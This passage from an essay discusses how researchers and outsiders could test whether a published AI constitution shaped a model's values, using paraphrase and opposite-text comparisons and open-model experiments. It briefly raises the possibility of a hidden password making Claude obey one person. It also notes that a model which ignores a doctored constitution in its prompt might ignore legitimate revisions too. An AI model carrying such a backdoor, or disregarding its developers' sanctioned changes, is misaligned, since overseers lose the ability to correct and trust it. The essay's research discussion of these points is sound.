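The first two outcomes have identical paraphrase results, so we need the opposite text to distinguish them. If it produces a gap of 41 points, the content clearly made a difference. If the gap is only 3 points, the models would have behaved much the same whatever was in the constitution, which counts against the claim that it shaped this behavior. Later training may have overridden the text, or the models may have already learned the habit elsewhere.

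Even then, the researchers should check for a floor effect. If every model tells white lies 1 percent of the time, the test situations may have been too easy to reveal any difference between them.

In the last outcome, the text did influence the models, but much of that influence came from choices the writers probably thought of as style. They could truthfully say that their constitution shaped the model, but it would be misleading to say that the *principles* did, because the same principles in other words would have produced a noticeably different model. Before drawing that conclusion, the researchers should check the direction of the gaps. If the paraphrases make some models lie more and others less, while the opposite text always makes them lie more, then what the principles demand still has some effect.

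A constitution can shape some of a model's behaviors and not others. It might determine how a model handles white lies but have no effect on whether it helps with bioweapons, because everything else in its training already discourages that. A general statement that the constitution shaped "the model's values" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Researchers have partly filled in the row for opposite demands for trained models, and some of the gaps are large. The row for paraphrases is nearly empty. The closest substitute comes from AI judges, whose verdicts changed several times as often when Weng and colleagues made a policy more lenient as when they only rephrased it. That looks more like the first outcome than the last, but a judge's verdicts are only indirect evidence of how a trained model behaves.

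All of this concerns texts used in *training*. If a tester changes the constitution in a finished model's prompt, the lesson can be the reverse. Imagine giving Claude a doctored constitution that allows white lies. A model that treats the document as law should start telling them. One that has made honesty part of its character should carry on as before, like the grown child whose mother has changed her mind. Here, ignoring the text would be evidence that earlier training had worked. (The developer might not be entirely pleased, since a model that ignores bad revisions may ignore good ones too.)

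### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published more than the critics may imply. Anyone can read and freely reuse the constitution, and Anthropic has promised to keep the current version online and to report where Claude's behavior departs from it in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Askell said on the podcast that if Anthropic wants to change Claude's direction, it has to change the text and release the new version. The company has also described in general terms how it uses the document and published experiments such as those by Kutasov and colleagues. OpenAI publishes its model specification as well.

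Outsiders can use these texts to tell whether a behavior was intended, but not what caused it. Carlsmith showed the Yale audience a diagram of which influences on Claude are public, and many of those influences are not public. Anthropic makes many choices when it turns the text into training data, and it keeps some of its techniques secret for commercial reasons. Carlsmith also pointed out that the public text could not rule out a hidden password that made Claude obey one person.

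To test claims that a constitution shaped a model's values, outsiders would need at least a good sample of the training data, a record of which draft trained which model, and some results from models trained on a different constitution or on none. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* reports that about 15 AI safety staff and fellows met to discuss the document on the evening after its release. They recommended, among other things, more openness about the character training process.

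Researchers can experiment on open models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the better answers in *Open Character Training* come from a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, with a constitution in its prompt. Since the code is public, anyone with enough computing power can change one sentence of a constitution and rerun the whole process. The results might not carry over to Claude, partly because these constitutions consist of short statements beginning "I am", while Anthropic's is a long essay. According to *A list of research directions in character training*, it is still an open question which differences between constitutions matter most.

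Some comparisons between models trained on the constitution and "control" models will get harder over time. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi points out that the constitution and extensive discussion of it will end up in future models' training data, including that of other companies' models. A later control model's training data may therefore contain the constitution many times, even if its developers never deliberately trained the model on it.
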